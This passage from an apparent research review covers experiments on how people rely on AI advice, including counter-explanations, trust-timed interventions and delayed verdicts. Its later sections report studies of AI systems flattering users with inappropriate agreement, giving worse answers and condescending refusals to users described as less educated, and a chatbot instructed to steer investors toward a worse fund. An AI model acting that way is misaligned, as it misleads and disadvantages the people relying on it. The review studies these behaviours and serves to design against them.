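| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| RSR | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people much worse at resisting wrong advice (measured by RSR), and the effect was significantly larger with GPT-4 than with the dashboard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, although people who chatted with GPT-4 took nearly three times as long as people without explanations. Each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations, so individual ratios are rough, but the drop in RSR is too large and consistent to be chance.

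According to the paper's abstract, the chat gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. On their one objective measure, people who used the GPT-4 chat did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. This measure compared the three features that participants said had most influenced their own decisions with the three that had most influenced the AI. It is a poor test of understanding, because someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly.

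In an exploratory analysis, people who rated their understanding and the explanations more highly also over-relied on the AI more. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more thoroughly than they do. The GPT-4 chat was the most flexible and fluent interface, which may have strengthened the illusion.

The evaluative chat, the closest to a two-sided explanation in this experiment, did not improve trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chat. But it kept the recommendation on the screen and commented on the user's reasons without making a case for both decisions.

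AI advice can also make people more confident without any interactive explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

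When no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI available, they declined between 1% and 6%. One experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake | 29.6 | 75.9 | 28% | 10% |
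| 10 cents gained or lost per answer | 37.7 | 73.5 | 33% | 17% |

The fall in accuracy is unsurprising, since the advice was almost always wrong. The rise in confidence matters more for this question because it shows that people can feel much surer of their answers while knowing no more about the subject. With financial incentives, people consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but the confidence of those who had AI available hardly changed.

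The experiments didn't vary the explanations, so they can't show whether an opposing argument would help. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that a chatbot gives one decisive answer, while a web search may turn up conflicting sources. They also cite earlier research in which conflicting information lowered people's confidence. A two-sided explanation would bring back some of that conflict and might make people more willing to say they don't know. That would help when the evidence is unclear but hurt when false balance makes clear evidence look unclear.

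Two-sided explanations are usually longer than one-sided ones, and there is some reason to think the extra text would raise users' confidence rather than lower it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong.

Designers also cannot rely on what users prefer. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged claims before and after reading advice written in one of eight rhetorical patterns. Confidence rose with all eight, but accuracy improved significantly with only five. The pattern people liked best did not significantly improve accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons.

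Even when explanations improve understanding, they may not make people more cautious. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that give a range of changes that would alter an AI's price estimate, instead of a single change. These explanations improved participants' own price estimates, which the researchers used as a measure of understanding, but also made participants rely on the AI more. Participants did not become significantly better at replicating the AI's estimates, so their improved price estimates may partly reflect good use of the information on the screen rather than better understanding.

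### What the two-sided experiments measured

The next table shows which outcomes the main two-sided experiments measured, though it may not include every such study. The last three rows cover experiments that tested understanding but did not show users arguments for both answers. A dash means the outcome is not among a study's main results.

| Study | What people saw | Over-reliance | Acceptance of right advice | Tested understanding | Felt understanding | Time |
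|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Two arguments, no verdict | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Reingold and colleagues | A recommendation and another classifier's case against it | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Two arguments, then a chat with the AI | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | A debate or a single adviser | With a single adviser | With a single adviser | – | – | – |
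| Le and colleagues | Evidence for every price | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Tian and colleagues | Evidence for every price, or criticism of the user's reasoning | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Reasons for the AI's choice over a likely mistake | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Gajos and Mamykina | An explanation with or without a recommendation | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| He and colleagues | A dashboard or a chat | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

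None of the table's experiments on two-sided explanations tested understanding, so they give no direct evidence of whether these explanations teach people more or less than one-sided ones.

Of the two experiments that measured both over-reliance and some form of understanding, neither found that both improved. In one, explanations of a likely mistake taught people more but did not change over-reliance. In the other, the GPT-4 chat increased over-reliance and reduced understanding.

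Measuring these outcomes separately is not difficult. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) studied the order of information in explanations of recommendations. Participants read an explanation, and after it disappeared, they said whether they would accept the recommendation. They then answered two multiple-choice questions, one about a detail and one that required combining at least two pieces of information. After that, they rated how well they had understood.

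The order matters because answering questions about the content first could have changed what people accepted. The multiple-choice questions tested short-term memory as well as comprehension, as acknowledged in the paper. For a two-sided explanation, the test could also include a question about how strong the evidence was on each side. This would identify people who picked the right answer, and so would pass an ordinary test, but wrongly thought the evidence was evenly split.

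### Correcting false balance

The simplest remedy is to state how strong each side is. In the drug example, the explanation could begin with the fact that nine trials found a benefit and one didn't, then describe the arguments. Le and colleagues did something similar with house prices by giving each fact a numerical weight for or against each price.

Someone has to judge how strong the evidence is on each side. If the AI does, a statement that one side is much stronger works as a recommendation, as the one-sided weights for the mispriced house did, and it misleads people when the AI has the weights wrong. Presenting both sides equally also misleads people when the evidence is lopsided. Basing the statement of strength on something the reader can check, such as the number and size of the trials, is safer than relying on the model's own confidence.

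Another approach is to name the pieces of evidence that conflict. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) present CLUE, a method that explains why a language model is unsure about a claim. Readers can't learn what to check from a figure such as "73% confident" or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Sun, Warren and colleagues also argue that people find such figures hard to interpret, and that such phrases often don't match the model's real uncertainty.

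CLUE starts with a claim and two documents. The model gives a probability to each of three verdicts: the documents support the claim, refute it or do neither. The software then calculates the entropy of these probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$u = -\left(p_1 \ln p_1 + p_2 \ln p_2 + p_3 \ln p_3\right)$$

If the probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is 0.39. If they are 50%, 40% and 10%, it is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10, which occurs when all three verdicts are equally likely.

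Next, the software looks for the phrases behind this uncertainty. It uses the model's attention weights to find pairs of phrases that the model connected strongly, either between the claim and a document or between two documents. A language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the original model receives the three most important pairs and writes an explanation of how they affected its certainty. A second version of the method also steers the model's attention towards those phrases as it writes.

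The resulting explanation might be that the model is only 60% certain because one document reports a rise in cases while the other reports a fall. The reader then knows which two sentences to compare. CLUE reports only the conflicts it finds in the documents, whereas writing a pair of opposing essays means inventing a case for any side that has no evidence.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflected the model's real uncertainty by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the text. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention an inserted word that changed the model's uncertainty a lot. With ordinary instructions, the correlation was slightly negative for all three models on both sets of claims (−0.13 to −0.03). CLUE raised it to at most 0.10, which is still weak.

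The explanations were also incomplete. At best, they covered only 44% of the conflicts and agreements the model had been told to describe, and about a fifth of those they mentioned were not on the list. People rated CLUE's explanations as more helpful and informative than ordinary ones, but such ratings don't reliably show what readers have understood.

Warren and colleagues used CLUE to write the explanations of the AI's certainty in their fact-checking experiment, then lightly edited them. These explanations did not measurably change which verdicts people accepted. The experiment did not test whether readers could say afterwards where the documents conflicted or which side had the better evidence.

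Pointing out a conflict can create false balance if the sources differ in quality. Saying only that a large medical review and an anonymous blog post disagree is accurate, but it makes them sound equally credible. CLUE labels agreement and disagreement without judging the reliability of the sources, although Sun and colleagues recognise that fact-checkers need to do so. Readers could judge reliability themselves if they saw who wrote each document and read both. But in Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI most tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. The readers most inclined to believe a misleading summary may therefore be the least likely to check it.

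## Should counterarguments be shown always, or only when a user is likely to over-rely?

People who trust an AI most tend to check it least, so a designer might show counter-explanations only to them and spare everyone else the extra reading. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that in many settings AI systems will need to estimate how much people overtrust them and counter it where necessary. Choosing when to show a counter-explanation matters because it can also lead someone to reject good advice.

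The effect of counterarguments depends heavily on when they are shown. In an invented example, an AI makes 300 recommendations on two-option questions and can identify which ones are uncertain. A counter-explanation makes users 20 percentage points less likely to accept wrong advice and 10 points less likely to accept right advice.

| | Uncertain advice | Confident advice | All advice |
|---|---|---|---|
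| Right recommendations | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Correct answers gained | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Correct answers lost | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Overall change | +5 | −17 | −12 |

Showing the counter-explanation every time reduces the number of correct answers by 12, while showing it only with uncertain advice increases the number by 5. Uncertain advice is more likely to be wrong, but a user's trust doesn't make the AI's next answer any worse. A trusting user accepts more wrong advice, which a counter-explanation could prevent, but she also accepts more right advice, which it could lead her to reject. Showing counter-explanations to trusting users therefore helps only if most of the advice they reject as a result is wrong.

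### Using trust as the trigger

Srinivasan and Thomason tested this in *Adjust for Trust*. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed written cases with four options. Each condition had 30 people in the lay study and 20 in the doctor study. Everyone answered 30 problems, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right about 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

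These ratings predicted how people treated the next piece of advice. When the doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% if it was higher.

One group then saw counter-explanations only when their latest trust rating was above 8, another saw them every time, and a third never saw them. GPT-4o wrote the counter-explanations, with instructions to say that it believed the advice and then give one or two reasons the advice might be wrong. In one case, the AI diagnosed acute laryngitis, and the counter-explanation added that pain in the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis instead.

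At moments of high trust, timed counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20% across laypeople and doctors. The sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates fell by 19% to 36%. The paper does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes, but they fit together better as percentage points. The AI was right in roughly half of its disagreements with laypeople, so a two-point fall in the sum should raise their accuracy by about one point, and the reported accuracy gains are close to half the reported falls in the sum.

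These figures cover only the problems on which people first disagreed with the AI, so accuracy over all 30 problems must have risen by less.

In at least one setting, the total fell by more than over-reliance did, so people there must also have rejected less of the right advice. This is odd, because the counter-explanations argued against the advice. A weak objection may reassure people. For example, when the AI answered that water dissolves salts because it is strongly polar, the only objection in the counter-explanation was that a low pH might help with certain salts.

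Using GPT-4o may also have made the counter-explanations unusually good. The simulated AI made mistakes at random, including on questions that GPT-4o could probably have answered correctly. On those questions, GPT-4o could give strong reasons against the wrong answer, but a system that had made the mistake itself might not have been able to.

Showing counter-explanations every time helped less than showing them only when users were likely to over-rely. With the overconfident AI, it left trusting users worse off than showing none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people look less closely at counter-explanations that always appear. Showing supporting explanations when trust was below 5 reduced under-reliance, and the two kinds of timed explanation worked well together in a single session.

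### A test with a real language model

The researchers repeated the combined design with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, and two groups of 30 laypeople. One group saw supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. The other saw only the model's answer and confidence. The table gives the results.

| | Trust rating | No explanations | Timed explanations |
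|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | Below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | Above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both error rates | Below 5 or above 8 | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy | Below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Over-reliance at high trust fell by 14 percentage points, a quarter of its original level. People also got better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. The gap between the share of right advice they accepted and the share of wrong advice they accepted, which is 100% minus the sum in the third row, rose from 16.5 points to 31.8. The timed explanations therefore did more than make people generally warier or more willing to agree.

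The same model gave the advice and the reasons against it, so a stronger model's knowledge can't explain these results. The model answered each question ten times, and the most common answer became its advice. Each counter-explanation was the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer, so if all ten attempts agreed, the user saw none. Trusting users therefore saw counter-explanations only when the model was somewhat unsure. Because the model's uncertainty acted as a second trigger, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from using trust as the trigger.

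### Why the result may not carry over

The samples were even smaller than they look. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled decisions from everyone in a condition, so people who often reported high trust counted for more. When they instead calculated rates per person, they included only people with at least three relevant decisions. At low or high trust, most conditions then had fewer than 10 people for measuring over-reliance or under-reliance, and fewer than 5 for measuring the sum of the two.

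The comparison is also weakened because a counter-explanation can change how much a person trusts the AI afterwards, and so which later problems count as moments of high trust. Even with random assignment, the groups may differ in who reached high trust and on which problems.

Outside experiments, people rarely find out straight away whether the AI was right. A doctor may wait weeks for a test to confirm a diagnosis, and someone who asks a chatbot for career advice may never know. Without that feedback, trust would depend more on how sure people are of their own answers and how good they think the AI is, and they may be wrong about both. High trust might therefore not predict over-reliance as it does in experiments.

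Rating their trust after every answer had little effect on people's decisions. Over-reliance was 34.8% among laypeople who gave ratings and 37.2% among those who did not. But few users would agree to give ratings that often, so the researchers tried to infer trust from the course of the session. They tested five methods, including a count of how often the AI had been right in the last five problems and a statistical model of how each outcome changed trust. They fitted the methods to 45 sessions and tested them on another 30.

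The best method's estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (r = 0.51). No method had an F1-score above 0.50 for detecting either high or low trust. A detector with that score might miss half the moments of high trust and be wrong half the times it reported one. These methods also used information about whether the AI's earlier answers were correct, which a real system would often lack.

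High trust is appropriate when the AI is much more accurate than the user, so a system that shows counterarguments whenever trust is high will sometimes make the user's decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing a user's trust with the AI's reliability instead of intervening whenever trust passes a fixed level.

### Other ways to choose the moment

A system can be set to show a counterargument only when its own confidence is low, as in the example with 300 recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested explanations that covered only the AI's top answer when the AI was confident, and its top two answers when it was not. These explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy compared with simply showing the AI's confidence. The approach needs no information about the user, but it fails when the AI is confidently wrong,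 which is when a user most needs a counterargument.

Another option is to measure how often a particular person over-relies. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used probe questions to predict whether someone would over-rely later. This measures the behaviour directly, whereas trust is only an indirect sign of it. But a short test gives a noisy estimate. Suppose a user accepts half of all wrong advice, and a system tests her with five wrong recommendations. She has a 19% chance of accepting at least four and a 19% chance of accepting at most one, so the system would misjudge her badly more than a third of the time. Giving people wrong advice on purpose would also be unacceptable in a working hospital.

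A program can also learn from experience which kind of help to give. *Learning personalized decision support policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a contextual bandit, a method that tries different kinds of support, records how well the user decides with each, and increasingly chooses the kinds that have worked for similar problems. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this assumes people respond to a given kind of support the same way over time. If a user's trust rises after a run of good advice, support that used to make her think may stop working.

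In *Towards optimizing human-centric objectives in AI-assisted decision-making with offline reinforcement learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used records of earlier users to train a program to choose among kinds of support, partly by the user's need for cognition. They trained some versions to make people's decisions more accurate and others to help people learn about the task. Accuracy was easier to improve, and the versions trained for learning improved learning only some of the time. A reward based only on accurate decisions gives no credit for teaching, so designers who want users to understand more have to include learning in the reward.

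Users can also decide when they want more information. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether two photographs showed the same man. In one of their three pre-registered experiments, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could press a key to see how similar it rated the faces. They asked for this rating on 12.0% of the pairs where the verdict was right and 19.9% of those where it was wrong. The AI was wrong on 7.5% of all pairs and about 12% of the pairs for which people requested a rating, so a request was only a weak sign that the verdict was wrong. People followed the verdict less often after asking for the rating, which lowered their accuracy when the verdict was right. The researchers think people asked because they already doubted the verdict.

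### Slowing people down without arguing

Counter-explanations may work partly by making people pause. *Adjust for Trust* tested this by making trusting users wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice and asking them to consider it carefully. The pause improved their decisions, although it gave them no new information. When trust was low, users instead saw a message for 10 seconds before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking. This did little to reduce errors. The researchers tested pauses only on the science questions, and only with the AI whose confidence was accurate.

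A pause is a form of cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had some people wait for the AI's advice, others answer first, and others request the advice if they wanted it. They reported combined results for these designs, so it is hard to tell how well each one worked alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that the benefits of cognitive forcing often come with lower usability and satisfaction. It also describes research on a gentler alternative, links to sources, which encouraged people to accept right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones, while explanations raised trust in both.

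Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three other interventions in *To rely or not to rely?*, the experiment on law-school questions and image estimates. Each participant answered two questions of each kind, with GPT-4o's advice in one of four forms:

- Some saw the ordinary advice.
- Others also saw a warning that encouraged them to verify it.
- A third version highlighted words the model had been unsure of.
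- The last version gave guidance towards the answer but left the user to work out what it was.

The last version is a partial explanation, like the explanations without recommendations that helped people learn about nutrition. It made people better at sticking with their own judgement when they should, on both tasks, but they took significantly more time. Highlighting had the smallest effect on reliance and worsened people's impressions of the advice. A highlighted word may also mislead, because the model's uncertainty can be about how to phrase a sentence rather than whether it is true.

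Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law-school questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. An improvement from such a simple measure is encouraging, but the experiment included only two law-school questions, and others might have produced a different result. An unchanging warning may also lose its effect as people get used to it, and nobody in the experiment saw it more than four times.

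### Advice that arrives late

Kokje and colleagues tested whether people judge advice better if they look at the problem first. Their AI was right on 92.5% of the photograph pairs, far more often than in most experiments on over-reliance. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict immediately for half the pairs and could request it for the other half, which they did only 27% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but on pairs the AI got right, people did slightly worse when they had to ask for its verdict (p = 0.049).

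In another experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without help, 40 with the AI's verdict shown immediately, and 40 with a delayed verdict. In the delayed version, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The table is calculated from the shares of right and wrong decisions in the paper. An answer that matches the AI's verdict counts as agreement, even if the person didn't see the verdict.

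| | Verdict shown immediately | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with a right verdict | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Agreed with a wrong verdict | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Correct decisions | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 2.13 | 2.03 |

People were more accurate with either version than when working alone, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Under the broad definition of over-reliance, however, the opposite happened in this experiment. People who saw the verdict only after a disagreement ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often and rejected its right answer less often.

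The difference comes from what the researchers counted. They found that people followed delayed verdicts less often, but those verdicts appeared only when people had already disagreed with the AI. Immediate verdicts also included easy pairs on which almost anyone would have agreed. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, people had independently made the same mistake, so the delayed system showed them nothing. A system that shows its verdict only when it differs from the user's can't prompt her to reconsider a mistake they share, but a counter-explanation shown when they agree could.

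When delayed verdicts did appear, people were good at telling right ones from wrong ones. They switched to 59% of the right verdicts and 16% of the wrong ones, a d-prime of about 1.2, compared with roughly 0.43 in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Perhaps they did better because two faces are easy to compare again. But people who correctly changed their minds were no more confident than people who made mistakes, so they may have followed good advice without seeing why it was right.

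### When people already reject too much

Any of these measures can do harm when people tend to ignore good advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied online fact-checking and found that people changed their minds less than the AI's predictions justified, mainly because they put too much faith in their own judgement rather than too little in the AI. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in their analysis was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave uncertain ones to people, who would still see its prediction. Showing people the predictions added very little to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

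In such a setting, routine counter-explanations would give people more reasons to reject the AI's advice, which they already do too often. The risk grows with the AI's accuracy, and on the photograph pairs the AI was right more than 12 times as often as it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues therefore consider under-reliance the greater concern when an AI far outperforms people. They still favour some extra scepticism for high-risk tasks such as passport control, where one kind of mistake may do much more harm than the other.

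*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, finds that people may neglect useful AI because it is opaque or threatens their autonomy, yet may also over-rely on deficient systems. This favours adjusting the explanation to the situation over adding the same warning everywhere. But if users' overconfidence in their own judgement causes much of the under-reliance, trust in the AI is the wrong thing to measure. A user can rate her trust in the AI 7 out of 10, too high to trigger a supporting explanation in Srinivasan and Thomason's design, and still reject its advice because she rates herself 9. She needs a reason to doubt her own answer, but a system that measures only her trust in the AI cannot detect this.

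## When does tailoring an explanation become steering the user?

A system that estimates what a user knows, how much she trusts it and where she is likely to make mistakes can use those estimates either to help her judge its advice or to get her to agree with it.

Suppose a used-car assistant has learned from earlier conversations that a buyer doesn't know what a timing belt is, believes that a car with one previous owner has always been well maintained, and hates missing a bargain. She asks about a one-owner car with 98,000 miles and no receipt for a new belt. The assistant estimates that the price is £700 too high.

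The assistant can adapt to what the buyer knows by explaining what the belt does and what a new one costs. It can also adapt to what she believes, either by pointing out that a single owner may still not have replaced the belt, much as the contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment addressed people's likely mistakes, or by agreeing that one owner is a good sign and not mentioning the belt. A third option is to adapt to what will persuade her. An assistant paid for by the dealer might mention that similar cars sell within a week, which may be true but has nothing to do with whether this car is worth the price.

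Tailoring becomes steering when a system picks reasons for their effect on the user's choice rather than their relevance to it. The user can't easily detect this, because every sentence may be accurate and she never sees the explanation another user would get. It can also happen without anyone intending it. COMPASS chooses its style based on what users have accepted before. A system that chose its reasons the same way would learn which reasons persuade people, whether or not they are good reasons.

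People who can't follow an explanation have to accept or reject the advice without understanding the reasons for it, which is the case for tailoring explanations. Giving everyone the same text doesn't avoid the problem, since any text suits some readers better than others. *ELI-Why* (2025), which tests explanations written for three educational backgrounds, argues that readers' expectations of an answer differ with their education. The study prompted language models to leave out greetings and ornamental words so that the versions would differ in the knowledge they assumed and not just in style.

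### Agreeing with the user

Language models tend to side with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Because agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,298 messages, each written on behalf of a particular fictional person and designed to draw agreement. They sent the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person.

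Placing the user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, from roughly 22%. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were not just reacting to the presence of a profile. The rate also varied with how the user wrote. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14% of those that signalled a lot.

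The narrow definition of over-reliance excludes mistakes that this kind of flattery reinforces, because the user is already wrong when she asks. The assistant makes her more confident in a mistake that a good explanation might have corrected.

Tests with fictional people and purpose-written messages show how sensitive models are to a profile, but not how often they flatter real users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students sent a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. These were adapted from Reddit posts, and other users had judged each post's writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

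The table shows how often this happened when the model had no information about the user, and the estimated change, in percentage points, when it received a student's chat history or a memory profile based on that history.

| Model | No user information | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
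| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which the researchers suspect mattered more than the information in the profile. Llama 4 Scout also became more agreeable after conversations that contained nothing about the user, so not all of its change came from personal information.

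In a second test, two models explained a policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, with and without a student's chat history. The students then rated how closely each explanation matched their own political views. The history made no overall difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics accurately, its explanations moved towards those views by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Two students could ask the same question and read about different policies without knowing it.

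Other evidence suggests that personal information can make models more willing to challenge a user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of a user's age, education, personality and similar traits. When asked for personal advice, the models offered more emotional support but accepted the user's framing of the problem less often. For moral judgements, the descriptions increased emotional support but did not change how readily the models accepted the user's framing. In debates, however, the models became more open to the user's position. In longer debates, tested with only one model, the model abandoned its position more often when the other side argued from personal experience.

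These results don't necessarily conflict with the others. Kelley and Riedl's descriptions contained traits rather than opinions and were unrelated to the question, like the mismatched profiles that made little difference in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. A profile seems most likely to produce flattery when it reveals what answer the user would like to hear.

Kelley and Riedl argue that personalisation should ideally change how a model communicates without changing what it treats as true. This is a sensible aim, but a gentle tone can obscure a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a language model's response to it. The experiment covered responses that disagreed indirectly or mixed disagreement with affirmation, and most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that a false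 statement was false. A response can therefore be factually accurate but too tactful to correct the user's misconception.

Many developers train their models on people's choices between pairs of responses, which may unintentionally encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of these choices. In one, from users of a public site for comparing chatbots, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time. This gap grew to 23 percentage points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In another collection, designed to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims. How developers collect preferences may therefore affect how much a model learns to flatter.

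Instructions to be kind can have the same effect. The researchers had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained on criteria that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite. The researchers had picked 20 values they expected to cause trouble, but randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Even so, a designer who asks for "supportive" explanations should check whether the AI still corrects users' mistakes.

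### Worse answers for people judged to know less

A novice may need simpler wording than an expert but needs the same facts. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether language models give everyone the same facts. They put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, and varied the user's education, command of English and country. Each question had one right answer, so a model had no legitimate reason to answer differently for different people.

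All three models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) answered fewer questions about misconceptions correctly when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. The drop was largest for people described as both. On the science questions, GPT-4's decline was small enough to be due to chance.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. In some refusals, Claude said the topic seemed too technical for someone with the user's background, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

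The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and real users rarely introduce themselves like this. The models are also long out of date, and newer ones may treat people more equally. But the experiment shows a risk that grows as assistants store more information about their users. Someone who gets a worse answer because the system classified her as a novice is also the user least able to notice.

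Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be one cause. People with less expertise may give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model trained on those ratings could learn to give less accurate answers to users who resemble them. If so, the same training could produce both flattery and unequal answer quality.

### A chatbot with a fund to promote

An explanation can also steer people towards what someone else wants. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested this with 2,100 investors recruited online. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much to put into a fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index but charged different fees.

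Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. If an investor pays in x units each period, the two funds grow in proportion to:

$$A = (x - 2) \times 0.91 \qquad B = (x - 6) \times 0.97$$

For payments of 50 units, A comes to 43.68 and B to 42.68, so A is better. For payments of 100 units, A comes to 89.18 and B to 91.18, so B is better. The two are equal at about 66.7 units. Both funds rise and fall with the same index, so market movements don't change which one is better. No investor has a good financial reason to prefer the worse fund, which makes it easy to tell good advice from bad.

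Some investors chose without advice. Others talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one randomly chosen fund. In one version, the researchers said the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, had another participant play the bank, and told investors that this participant's bonus depended on the investor's choice. Another group talked to a human adviser who would earn a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. The table also includes a smaller group of 200 investors whose advisers said they worked in finance.

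| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Layperson | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by more than 23 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. With effects of this size, investors would benefit from such a chatbot only if it promoted the better fund more than about 55% of the time.

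The model could give good advice, since it picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trials when the researchers asked neutrally. They gave it only the fees, the amount invested and the instruction to promote a fund, without suggesting any persuasion tactics. Each fund had the lower charge for one of the two fees, so a chatbot could make a plausible case for either fund by stressing its lower fee.

Some people who chose well alone were easy to mislead. Among investors who put in at least 67 units, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did so when either chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues doubt that financial literacy alone is enough protection. However, the better fund for these investors also had the lower management fee, so many may have picked it by a rule of thumb. People who had worked out the answer might have been harder to mislead.

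Knowing that the bank had an interest didn't measurably protect investors. But they weren't told which choice earned the bonus, so they couldn't check whether the advice matched the bank's interest. A more specific warning might work better. However, Greubel and colleagues cite a study by Salvi and colleagues in which disclosing that a product was sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

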